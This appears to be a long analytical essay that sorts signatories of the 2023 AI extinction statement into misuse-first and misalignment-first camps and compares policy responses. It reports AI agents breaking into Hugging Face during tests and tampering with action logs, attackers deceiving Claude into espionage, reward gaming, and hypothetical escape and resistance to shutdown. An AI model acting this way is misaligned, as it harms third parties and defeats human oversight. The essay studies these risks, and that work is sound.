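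The best available estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this projection depends on limited data and simplified models. A shortage of computing power might also prevent the speedup, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If those tests must grow with the largest models, improvements in software alone could not cause explosive progress.

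The paper names three dangers. The first is that AI would advance faster than society could adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it out person by person. This danger includes misuse, though the paper also lists unemployment and loss of control under it.

The second danger is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice a problem and might lose the skill to fix it. A misaligned system could then "poison" the systems it helps build by passing on its goals. The paper's example of an escape is the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More capable systems might survive outside their developers' computers and be very hard to remove.

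The third danger concerns power. A government could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, or a few people with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate officials. Bengio had described much the same fear at Davos. Most of this is misuse, because someone would intend it.

Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare for all three dangers and do not rank them. They mention human extinction only once, as the most extreme result of losing control. That matches what Hinton and Bengio have said on their own, but with so many authors we can't tell who insisted on which sentence. The paper is not entirely the work of outsiders, since one author, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism.

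Andrew Barto, Dawn Song and Eric Horvitz are also co-authors, which makes five of the sixteen. This changes little for Barto and Song, who were already classified under "both, without a ranking". It matters more for Horvitz, whose statements on DNA screening were only about misuse. He has now put his name to the claim that people could lose control of AI systems and that humanity might not survive it. A shared paper is weaker evidence than an essay of his own, but it moves him from misuse-first towards "both, without a ranking".

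## How many fall on each side?

Six of the sixteen are still unclassified: Demis Hassabis, Scott Niekum, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Peter Norvig and Scott Aaronson. Hassabis is the easiest to classify because an interviewer once asked him almost exactly the question that determines the classes.

### Demis Hassabis and Scott Niekum

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he signed and is now its chair. In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether he worried more about people abusing the technology or about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that roughly matches human intelligence in all areas) learning to deceive and then escaping. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he replied that the two dangers "operate over different timescales and they're equally important to address". He said that preventing misuse meant keeping bad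 actors away from powerful systems without shutting out everyone else, and that he had not heard a clear solution. The other difficulty, he said, was keeping systems under control as they become more autonomous. Fridman then said that he worried more about the humans. Hassabis agreed that bad actors were a hard problem but did not change his answer.

That puts him under "both, without a ranking", and few of the other classifications have such direct support. He called the two "equally important to address", which is a statement about priorities, so he could still think one would do more damage, but he did not say so. He also declined to put a number on the chance that civilisation destroys itself, though he called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

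Press reports give a less settled picture. A month before the podcast, CNN's *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart, 2025) described Hassabis as "most concerned" about the misuse of AGI, but none of the quotations in the article goes that far. He told CNN that restricting bad actors' access was "one big thing", and that both risks were "important, challenging ones". In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he also dwells on powerful systems "in the wrong hands". In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* gave his two categories of risk, bad actors and autonomous systems, without ranking them.

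By October 2026 Hassabis was talking about the AI systems themselves. At a summit in Dublin he called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots", according to Daily Sabah's *AI hacks 'early warning shots' if systems not secure, Hassabis says*, and he thought later incidents could be much more serious. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* adds that he wanted secure environments for testing such agents, and early access to new systems for defenders so that they could fix flaws in their software before the general release. Hassabis would count as misuse-first based on the CNN article alone, but probably as misalignment-first based on the Dublin speech alone.

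Niekum's views are much less well documented. In NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, an edited interview from the day after the statement came out, the presenter asked whether unregulated AI would mean the end of civilisation. Niekum answered that people don't know how to tell AI systems accurately what they want. He gave the example of a robot that is taught to jump with a reward for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot may fetch a ladder and climb it, which earns the reward without a jump, and it may scratch something with a ladder that nobody wanted it to touch. He then asked listeners to imagine self-driving cars or weapon systems that take instructions just as literally.

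He mentioned misuse once, saying that systems like ChatGPT can write code that people could use for hacking. Asked about harm so far, he talked about misinformation and about facial recognition systems that work worse on Black people and have led to false arrests. He did not compare the dangers. But when asked how civilisation might end, he chose a machine that misunderstands its orders when he could have chosen a virus or a cyberattack, so misalignment-first is the better guess. Barto explained misalignment in much the same way but is counted under "both", because nobody had asked him how civilisation might end and he was also worried about propagandists.

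### Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng

Most of the evidence about Zhang comes from texts he signed with others. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by American and Chinese experts and officials. They quote Zhang in 2023 comparing every technology to nuclear technology and saying that "perhaps it would be best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". The comparison is as vague about causes as the May 2023 sentence, since uranium can kill people in a bomb or in a reactor accident.

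The joint texts are more specific. In 2023 Zhang, Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. Zhang signed the series' 2024 statement, which warns of catastrophic or even existential risks "from misuse and loss of control". The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was about attackers, and participants signed a statement on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang founded. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could master some cyberattack methods that only states have now.

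Zhang goes under "both, without a ranking", with low confidence. Judged by the London statement alone, Zhang would be misuse-first, but so would Bengio and Russell, who took part in the same meeting. The statement therefore probably reflects the meeting's agenda more than any participant's priorities.

Zeng has been more consistent. He now teaches at Renmin University in Beijing and heads an institute for AI safety and governance. Wasil and Durgin quote him as saying in 2023 that a future superintelligence "may see humans as humans see ants today", and asking why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other living things. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report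 by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

Three weeks later Zeng spoke at another conference in the city. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reported that his team had catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and had so far found fewer than 30 of them in large AI models. Models learn from what people have written online, so Zeng thinks that many of the risks have not yet appeared. He wants developers to combine outside rules with a kind of self-awareness and empathy that would let models form their own moral judgments. He did mention that people can provoke a poorly calibrated model into aggressive statements, but that is a very mild form of misuse.

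Zeng does not compare the two dangers in any of these reports. But when he talks about extinction, the AI system is the cause, and his main remedy would change the system itself. He therefore counts as misalignment-first, by the same kind of inference used to classify Esvelt as misuse-first. The inference is weaker for Zeng because it depends on short quotations that other people selected.

### Peter Norvig and Scott Aaronson

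Norvig, Aaronson, Hellman and Rees remain unclassified. Norvig and Aaronson cannot be placed from the count below because it does not draw on what either has written about AI risk. Aaronson has blogged for years, so "no usable record" would be the wrong label for him, and a post comparing misuse with misalignment would be stronger evidence than any interview. Norvig is best known for the textbook he wrote with Russell, but the two could agree on its technical content and still disagree about the dangers of AI.

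### The count

| Name | Field | Class | Deciding statement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | Misalignment-first | AI could end humanity with no bad actor involved | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Misalignment-first | Sees autonomous action by AI agents as the main threat | September 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | AI | Misalignment-first | Senate testimony that links extinction only to loss of control | July 2023 |
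| Yi Zeng | AI | Misalignment-first | AI could replace humans and cause their extinction, as 观察者网 reported | July 2026 |
| Scott Niekum | Robot learning | Misalignment-first | Told NPR that AI may take our instructions too literally | May 2023 |
| Kevin Esvelt | Biology | Misuse-first | Turned to engineered viruses when he could choose the subject | 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI | Both, without a ranking | Told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the two are "equally important to address" | July 2025 |
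| Dawn Song | Computer security | Both, without a ranking | Talk on AI cyberattacks, then remarks on models that deceive their overseers | November 2025 and April 2026 |
| Eric Horvitz | AI | Both, without a ranking | Post on toxins and pathogens, then a joint paper that covers loss of control | October 2025 and September 2026 |
| Andrew Barto | Reinforcement learning | Both, without a ranking | Interview about badly chosen goals and propagandists | April 2023 |
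| Ya-Qin Zhang | AI | Both, without a ranking | Joint statement on "misuse and loss of control" | 2024 |
| Bruce Schneier | Computer security | Neither | Blog post denying that AI poses a risk of extinction | June 2023 |
| Martin Hellman | Cryptography | Open | None yet | |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | Open | None yet | |
| Peter Norvig | AI | Open | None yet | |
| Scott Aaronson | Computer science | Open | None yet | |

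Of the sixteen signatories, five put misalignment first, one puts misuse first, five take both dangers seriously without ranking them, and one is in "neither". Nobody is under "no usable record", but the other four cases are open, so the count covers only twelve people. Ten of those twelve treat misaligned AI or loss of control as a serious danger, whether or not they put it first.

The table's classifications of Russell, Niekum, Barto and Schneier depend on statements from 2023, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so any of the four may think differently now.

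### Other meanings of "mainly fears"

The table takes "mainly fears" to refer to the catastrophe a scientist considers worst. If it refers instead to the one she expects soonest, the result is almost the reverse. Hinton, Bengio and Russell expect or describe misuse as the earlier danger. Hassabis implies the same, since he treats bad actors as a familiar problem and links loss of control to systems closer to AGI. Esvelt, Song, Horvitz and Zhang have each described or signed warnings of attacks that are possible now or within a few years, and none of them has put a date on loss of control in the statements used to classify them. That makes eight for misuse and none for misalignment. Schneier and Niekum pointed to harm that AI was already doing, mostly without an attacker, while Barto and Zeng gave no timing. The other four remain open.

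This version of the count may soon be out of date. In 2023 it was natural to see criminals as a present danger and uncontrolled machines as a future one, but the hacks that Hassabis called warning shots had already happened.

Grouped by what they have worked on, four signatories fall on each side. Esvelt, Song, Horvitz and Schneier have worked on defending people against attackers, although Song's team also tests whether models deceive their overseers. Russell, Bengio, Niekum and Zeng have worked on making AI systems pursue the right goals. The other eight made their careers mainly in something else, including Hinton, who helped invent the methods that now worry him.

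The count for the same sixteen people depends on what "mainly fears" means. It can be five to one for misalignment, eight to none for misuse, or four to four, and accurate quotations could support any of the three.

### What did they sign later?

Later texts that describe the danger in more detail can provide a check on the classifications. The most useful is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which was posted five months after the extinction statement and published in *Science* in May 2024. Five of the sixteen are among its 25 authors (Bengio, Hinton, Song, Zhang and Russell).

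In the paper, Bengio and colleagues warn of widespread damage to society, of people who use AI to do harm, and of "an irreversible loss of human control" over systems that act on their own. They do not rank these risks, and they acknowledge in the abstract that researchers lack consensus about how exactly extreme risks arise. But they give the three very different amounts of space. One sentence covers terrorists and criminals, and a few more cover warfare, surveillance and manipulation by powerful groups. Most of the discussion of risk is about systems that pursue the wrong goals and that people may be unable to stop.

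The paper's account of how people could lose control of AI closely resembles the one Bengio gave to the Senate forum in December 2023. The paper mentions human extinction once, at the end of its own account.

There is decent evidence that these five authors took extinction "from AI" to include extinction caused by machines that nobody can stop. This fits the classification of Hinton, Bengio and Russell as misalignment-first. It also suggests that Song and Zhang lean that way, but not strongly enough to reclassify either of them, since 25 coauthors can't each have chosen the paper's emphasis.

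At least three of the sixteen, again Hinton, Bengio and Russell, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. All three were already classed as misalignment-first, so their signatures confirm that classification and leave the totals unchanged. Song's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is a little more informative, because her best-known warnings are about cyberattacks.

Hinton, Bengio and Song also co-wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, together with Barto and Horvitz. Seven of the sixteen therefore co-wrote at least one of the two papers. Both papers are detailed, treat loss of control as a serious danger, and also discuss misuse. Esvelt and Schneier, whose classes fit worst with a fear of uncontrolled machines, did not co-write either paper.

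Joint texts are good evidence that a person takes a danger seriously, but they rarely show which danger she thinks is worse. The London meeting is a good example. If signing a text about control made a scientist misalignment-first, then signing a text about cyberattacks three years later would make the same scientist misuse-first.

### Switching the doubtful cases

Several classifications were close, so it is worth seeing what happens if they all go the other way.

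If every close call goes in favour of misuse, four signatories are misuse-first and two are misalignment-first. Bengio moves to "both" because he said at Davos that politics worried him more. Niekum and Zeng also move to "both", because neither has compared the dangers. Hassabis becomes misuse-first because of CNN's paraphrase, Zhang because of the London statement, and Horvitz because of his work on toxins.

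If every close call goes to misalignment, Barto becomes misalignment-first because he explained that danger most fully, Song because of her remarks about deceptive models, and Hassabis because of the Dublin speech. Esvelt returns to "both". The count is then eight misalignment-first and none misuse-first.

Between two and eight signatories could therefore be misalignment-first, and between zero and four could be misuse-first. Only Hinton and Russell are misalignment-first in both versions, and nobody is misuse-first in both. The four open names could widen either range by up to four.

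The two extremes are not equally likely. Misuse overtakes misalignment only if at least five of the six doubtful cases in the first version are counted as misuse, which would mean, for example, trusting a reporter's paraphrase over Hassabis's own answer. Misalignment probably does lead within this group of twelve, but the size of its lead is too uncertain to quote.

### People who speak and people who only sign

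Twelve people are too few to turn these totals into a percentage for the whole list. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, finding that five were misalignment-first would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

The signatories who can be classified are not a random sample. They have said enough in public for a reader to classify them, and people who speak often about AI risk may differ from those who only signed. Almost anyone can see why a terrorist with a capable chatbot would be dangerous. The argument that a machine might resist shutdown in order to pursue some harmless goal takes longer to explain. The people who explain it in interviews mostly believe it, while signatories who say little in public may never have looked at it closely.

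Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence for this. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked about "instrumental convergence", the researchers' name for the idea behind Hinton's argument from sub-goals. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term, and those least concerned about catastrophe were generally the least familiar with such ideas.

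Safety researchers and other academics also disagreed about whether we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) that we can, the safety researchers averaged 1.29 and the other academics 2.93. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and roughly nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply. He surveyed experts in general, not signatories, and his questions do not separate misuse from misalignment.

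If the quiet signatories resemble the experts in his survey, they were probably less likely than the famous ones to have uncontrollable machines in mind. But the opposite is also possible, because many of them may have heard about the statement from colleagues who worked on AI safety, and would then know the argument about shutdown very well. Without a survey of the signatories themselves, it is hard to say which group is larger.

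A wider survey allows a rough comparison, because it has separate categories for attacks and misaligned AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. If nobody took further precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment. They expected the misalignment figure to fall to 9% with affordable safety measures. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when the experts named their three greatest concerns, at 26.8%. The lead for misuse is small, though, and the margin of error on the 21% runs from 15% to 27.5%. A third category, "dangerous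 capabilities", scored 21.5% and covers harm by either route. Saeri and colleagues also defined catastrophe as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction, and asked only about the years to 2030. Their result is therefore closest to the "soonest" count of the sixteen, where misuse also came out ahead.

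## How far do the two dangers overlap, and do they call for different measures?

A single attack can involve both misuse and misalignment, and a rule against one may also prevent the other, so counting signatories as misuse-first or misalignment-first makes the two dangers look more separate than they are. To distinguish them in a particular case, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened even with well-meaning people in charge, which would rule out misuse as the cause, or even with a system that did exactly what its user wanted, which would rule out misalignment.

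### A person directs an obedient system to attack

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. The company concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

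People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as presenting public information as a stolen secret. The campaign was still misuse, because the attackers chose its goal and it would not have happened if they had meant well.

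Claude was not completely obedient, however. Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work, so the attackers had to trick it into believing it was helping a security firm test its defences. Anthropic did not intend its model to spy for anyone, so the campaign also exposed a weakness in the model's training. In December 2023, Bengio had listed failed safeguards among the ways an AI system can end up with a harmful goal.

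The attackers were to blame, but others could have stopped them. Anthropic could have caught them sooner or built a model that was harder to fool, and the victims could have had better security.

### A person releases a system with harmful goals

Bengio thought the simplest route to loss of control was for someone to tell a powerful AI system to put its own survival first. In his December 2023 statement, he wrote that deliberately working towards such a catastrophe should be a crime.

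This case starts as misuse, because someone wants the harm. It then becomes loss of control, possibly even for the person who released the system, since a system that puts its own survival first has no reason to make an exception for its creator. The case need not involve misalignment, because the system may be pursuing exactly the goal its user gave it.

Whoever supplies the system has the best chance of preventing harm. Bengio pointed out that it had cost researchers a few hundred dollars to remove the safety protections from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released to the public. A company can't take such a model back once people have copied it. Criminal law might deter some people, but probably not someone who hopes that machines will replace humanity.

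### A well-meant system attacks in pursuit of its task

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's tests of its own models, involved no malicious user. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

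The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", as the security news site CyberScoop quoted from the company's technical report. Persistence helps a system finish long tasks. It may also explain how an attack could happen without malice, because a very persistent system might try to get past a security barrier as it would any other obstacle.

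OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so one could also fairly blame the break-in on careless engineering. But that doesn't rule out misalignment, because the weak barriers would have done no harm if the models had kept to their task.

OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the attack, through stronger isolation or a quicker response to the warning signs. Hugging Face could only limit the damage. Restrictions on users would have made no difference, since only a few OpenAI staff had access to the research model. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models also hacked real systems during tests.

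Most of what is public about the break-in comes from OpenAI, the company that caused it. OpenAI says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two research groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't show how OpenAI handled any earlier warnings.

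Hinton took the break-in as a sign of worse to come. Hassabis, speaking about recent hacks by AI agents in general, asked for secure places to test the agents. The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, which five of the sixteen signatories co-wrote, uses the break-in as its example of an escape.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, drew a different conclusion from the espionage campaign, arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. It said its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells Claude, but the argument may still be right.

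### A system out of control uses a weapon

Suppose an AI system escapes its developers and uses a biological or computer virus against people who might switch it off. Nobody ordered the attack, so misalignment is the likely cause. But people who fear misuse worry about the same weapons, and the system has to get past the same barriers as a terrorist.

Bengio considered this possibility in his July 2023 testimony. He imagined a superhuman AI system with an internet connection and a bank account, and asked whether we could be sure that it would not earn money through fraud, pay people to carry out tasks or design a biological weapon. He thought this was hard to guarantee for a system with superhuman abilities. His argument depends heavily on assuming those abilities, since a moderately capable system might fail at several of these steps.

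The developer could have prevented the original escape. After that, preventing harm would depend on people who may know nothing about AI, such as the staff of a company that sells synthetic DNA. They might not be able to tell whether a person or a machine had placed an order, but they should refuse a dangerous one either way.

This case also makes the signatories' statements harder to interpret. A scientist who says she fears an AI-made pandemic may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot or of an AI system acting on its own, and she may not have decided which.

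### Which measures help against which danger?

The signatories' proposals mostly help against both dangers, but to different degrees.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and open weights | Strong | Moderate |
| Screening of DNA orders | Strong, but only in biology | Limits the damage |
| Cyber defence | Strong, but only for cyberattacks | Limits the damage and may hinder escape |
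| Testing before release | Strong | Moderate, if tests start early enough |
| Licensing | Depends on who obeys | Depends on who obeys |
| Alignment research | Moderate | Strong |
| A pause or slower development | Buys time | Buys time |

#### Limits on access and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or change the model. At the July 2023 hearing, all three witnesses worried about companies publishing these weights, which is called releasing "open weights". Amodei explained that a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but can do none of this after it publishes the weights.

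The espionage campaign supports his point, because Anthropic was able to ban the attackers' accounts. But the attackers had already misused a closed model, so keeping weights closed does not always prevent misuse.

Bengio told the senators that someone could cheaply retrain a published model for a harmful purpose, and recommended that governments have companies "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He had supported open-source software throughout his career, but he quoted a question from Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei thought that the models published so far posed fairly limited risks and that smaller ones could stay open, but he was worried about where the trend would lead in two or three years.

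Russell asked who should pay for the harm. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, we would hold the company partly liable, whatever the warning on the packet. Such liability would mostly reduce misuse, because it would make companies think about who might obtain their models.

Limits on access also help against misalignment. Bengio argued that open weights make it easier and cheaper for someone to build an uncontrollable system by accident, and that no government could track all the copies. However, access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was already about as restricted as possible.

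Restricting access leaves the most powerful systems in few hands, which worries people who fear structural harm. Bengio recognised this and suggested requiring a substantial share of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits to the public.

#### DNA screening and cyber defence

Screening DNA orders is a typical measure against misuse. Esvelt has tested how often suppliers miss dangerous orders, and Horvitz helped repair the software they rely on. The same screening could stop an AI system that orders DNA for its own purposes. But it does not make such a system less likely to exist, and it does not protect against one that attacks through computer networks.

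In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio also asked governments to monitor and restrict how biotechnology companies share sensitive data and create new organisms. More recently, Esvelt has proposed that chatbots answer certain questions only for people the AI company has vetted.

Song's proposal to prove mathematically that programs are free of flaws would also help against both dangers, because hospitals and power companies need secure software whether the intruder is a criminal or a runaway AI agent. Amodei asked for strict security standards for the computers on which companies store their models. He was concerned about theft, but better security could also make it harder for a model to copy itself to computers elsewhere.

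Russell's most ambitious proposal was to change computers themselves. They now run almost any program unless they detect that it is harmful. Russell wanted "machines that run nothing unless it's known to be safe". At first, the hardware could check for a digital signature from an approved software maker. Eventually, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware could check quickly.

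This might work because very few companies can make advanced chips, and a criminal could not easily build a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Russell proposed it to stop bad actors from running unsafe AI, but it would also leave an escaped system with fewer computers to run on. He admitted that the change would be a "huge lift" for governments, companies and users. It also requires knowing what a proof of safety for an AI system would have to show, which nobody knew in 2023.

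#### Testing before release

Amodei's main recommendation was mandatory testing. He wanted tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse to come first, but wrote that tests could also measure whether a system can escape control. He told the senators that testing was a "scaffolding" on which they could build other protections, since a programme that began with one danger could later cover more.

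Misalignment is harder to test for than misuse. Experts can test for misuse by asking a model for dangerous help and judging its answers. The quality of the experts matters, and Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity specialists with another company's use of graduate students. Researchers testing for misalignment have to find behaviour that nobody asked for and that may appear only in unusual circumstances. Amodei acknowledged that it was hard to detect all of a model's bad behaviours without first giving it to large numbers of users, which is what creates the risk.

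A test before release can also come too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and the research model mainly responsible was never meant for public release. Amodei had asked for checks at regular points during training, and Bengio wanted developers to fully train a potentially catastrophic system only after showing that it would be safe. Under either proposal, companies would still need somewhere secure to run the tests.

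To deal with tests that fail, Russell proposed that companies withdraw any system that breaks certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and keep it off the market until they could show that the system would not do so again. The threat of going out of business would give them a reason to understand their own systems. He also called for a kill switch that companies must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face would have met the condition about breaking into other computers, but a recall would have had little effect on a research model that was not on the market.

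All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report dangerous incidents. This would help with either danger, because a near miss at one company may be the only warning other companies get.

#### Licensing

Bengio compared licences for powerful AI with the rules for airline pilots, whom we select for skill and trustworthiness. He wanted licences for both companies and individuals, and registration for any system that takes more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Russell also supported licensing and did not think it had to be onerous. He noted that restaurants need about ten permits to open, yet roughly 50,000 open in the United States every year.

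A licence can set conditions against either danger, but those against misuse are easier to write. A regulator can require that a model not give instructions for making a chemical weapon, but Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. He pointed to nuclear power, where he recalled the standard rising from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years as engineers came to understand their reactors, a process he said AI researchers were only starting.

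Licences also do little to stop people who ignore them. Bengio told the senators that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but that it would not remove the risk, "especially for bad actors that don't follow the rules anyways". He did not show how he arrived at the number, so it is best read as an expression of confidence.

#### Alignment research

Alignment research reduces misalignment directly, because it aims to make systems pursue the goals that people intend. Russell described several approaches, including systems that learn what people prefer and systems that can reason only in ways that guarantee correct answers. He pointed out that none of them would stop someone from deliberately using an unsafe system, and he proposed safer computers to address this problem.

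The research still has some value against misuse. A model that better understands what people are trying to do may be harder to deceive, and the attackers in the espionage campaign succeeded partly by deceiving Claude with a false story. Bengio also hoped that aligned AI systems could help defend people against dangerous AI, whether it was controlled by a criminal or by nobody.

#### A pause or slower development

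Slowing AI development would give biologists time to improve DNA screening, programmers time to repair old software, and alignment researchers time to look for solutions before the most capable systems exist. But a pause on new models would not stop people from misusing those already available.

Who slows down also matters, because someone who mainly fears hostile governments may expect a pause in one country to help its rivals. Amodei used this argument in his 2023 testimony to explain why his company builds AI, writing that giving up the technology in the United States would hand its power to adversaries. Yet he also accepted that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome". Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, did not believe a pause would happen.

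Some restrictions slow down only one kind of research. Bengio suggested strict requirements or bans for highly advanced systems whose training might give them goals of their own, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Such a ban would reduce misalignment, but a terrorist could still use a chatbot that has no goals of its own. Hinton, Bengio and Russell went further when they signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

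### Is a perfectly obedient system safe?

The two fears conflict most sharply over obedience. A system that always does what people tell it would be a great achievement to someone who fears misalignment, but someone who fears misuse would object that it would help anyone do harm. The spies who used Claude, for example, would have had an easier time if it had obeyed them without question.

Bengio names two core challenges, alignment and politics. Solving the alignment challenge might make the political one harder, since a dictator could then trust his AI systems not to act against him.

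Building systems that refuse harmful orders can guard against misuse, but it also raises the danger of misalignment, because a system that rejects a terrorist's request on principle might also reject an engineer's attempt to correct it. The more developers rely on a system's own moral judgment, as Zeng would like them to, the more it matters whether that judgment is sound.

These aims are compatible in principle. A system could refuse to help with a weapon and still let its developers switch it off or retrain it. But whoever can retrain the system can also remove its refusals, so preventing misuse would still depend on the trustworthiness of the developers and of anyone who might steal the system or force them to hand it over.

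Defensive AI creates a similar conflict. People who fear cyberattacks want capable AI agents to find flaws before criminals do, but those who fear loss of control may see the same agents as a hazard, particularly after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even testing what attackers could do with a model requires letting the model attempt an attack. Bengio wanted research on defensive AI, but he warned the senators that careless work of this kind could produce a rogue AI.

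His answer to both conflicts was to avoid relying on any one system or government. In December 2023 he proposed several non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would share information and work on protecting against both misuse and runaway AI. If one laboratory's system escaped, or an authoritarian government seized it, the others could help defend against it. But each additional laboratory would be another place from which a powerful system could escape or be stolen.

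## Does citing the signatures as support for misalignment worries overstate agreement?

People cite the May 2023 signatures in support of at least three claims:

- AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Misalignment is one serious way in which that could happen.
- Misalignment is the main way.

A biologist who worries only about terrorists using AI would accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but might reject both claims about misalignment. A scientist who thinks misalignment is the main danger would accept all three claims. Whether a citation overstates agreement depends on which claim the writer is using it to support, and writers often leave that unclear.

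### How people cite the signatures

News reports of the launch mostly claimed only that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) wrote that experts were warning of "threats to humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". In The New York Times, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported a warning that the technology "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity". Neither opening gives a cause, and both are fair paraphrases of the sentence.

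KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* comes closer to a claim about misalignment. Right after naming Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton as signatories, the reporter added that worries about AI systems "outsmarting humans and running wild" had intensified. The reporter did not attribute these worries to the signatories, but most readers would assume the signatories share them, which is true of Hinton.

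80,000 Hours, effective altruism's career advice service, uses the signatures to support the claim that misalignment is one serious danger. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the statement first under a heading about why these risks are a pressing problem. Power-seeking systems try to gain resources and influence because these help them reach their goals. *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) explains that the article replaced one from 2022, which had treated misaligned power-seeking as the main concern but not the only one. The signatures now introduce an argument that is wholly about AI systems disempowering people. Still, a problem can be pressing without being the biggest one, so the signatures are being used to support a fairly modest claim.

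*Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the sentence and names six well-known signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis. ControlAI then writes that "the risk comes from the potential creation of superintelligent AI". The signatories did not say this, and Hassabis has called bad actors an equally important problem. ControlAI also claims that prohibiting superintelligence "can prevent this risk", although a terrorist might do terrible damage with a much weaker system. ControlAI does not quite claim that misalignment is the main danger, because people could misuse a superintelligence too. One of its supporters, the former British defence secretary Lord Browne, lists misuse among the dangers.

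The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, does think that misalignment is the main danger. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals. It cites the May 2023 sentence as "widely endorsed by senior researchers in the field", then gives its own view that the expected outcome of building such a system is human extinction. MIRI marks that view as its own, but a hurried reader may not notice that the senior researchers endorsed only the part about priorities.

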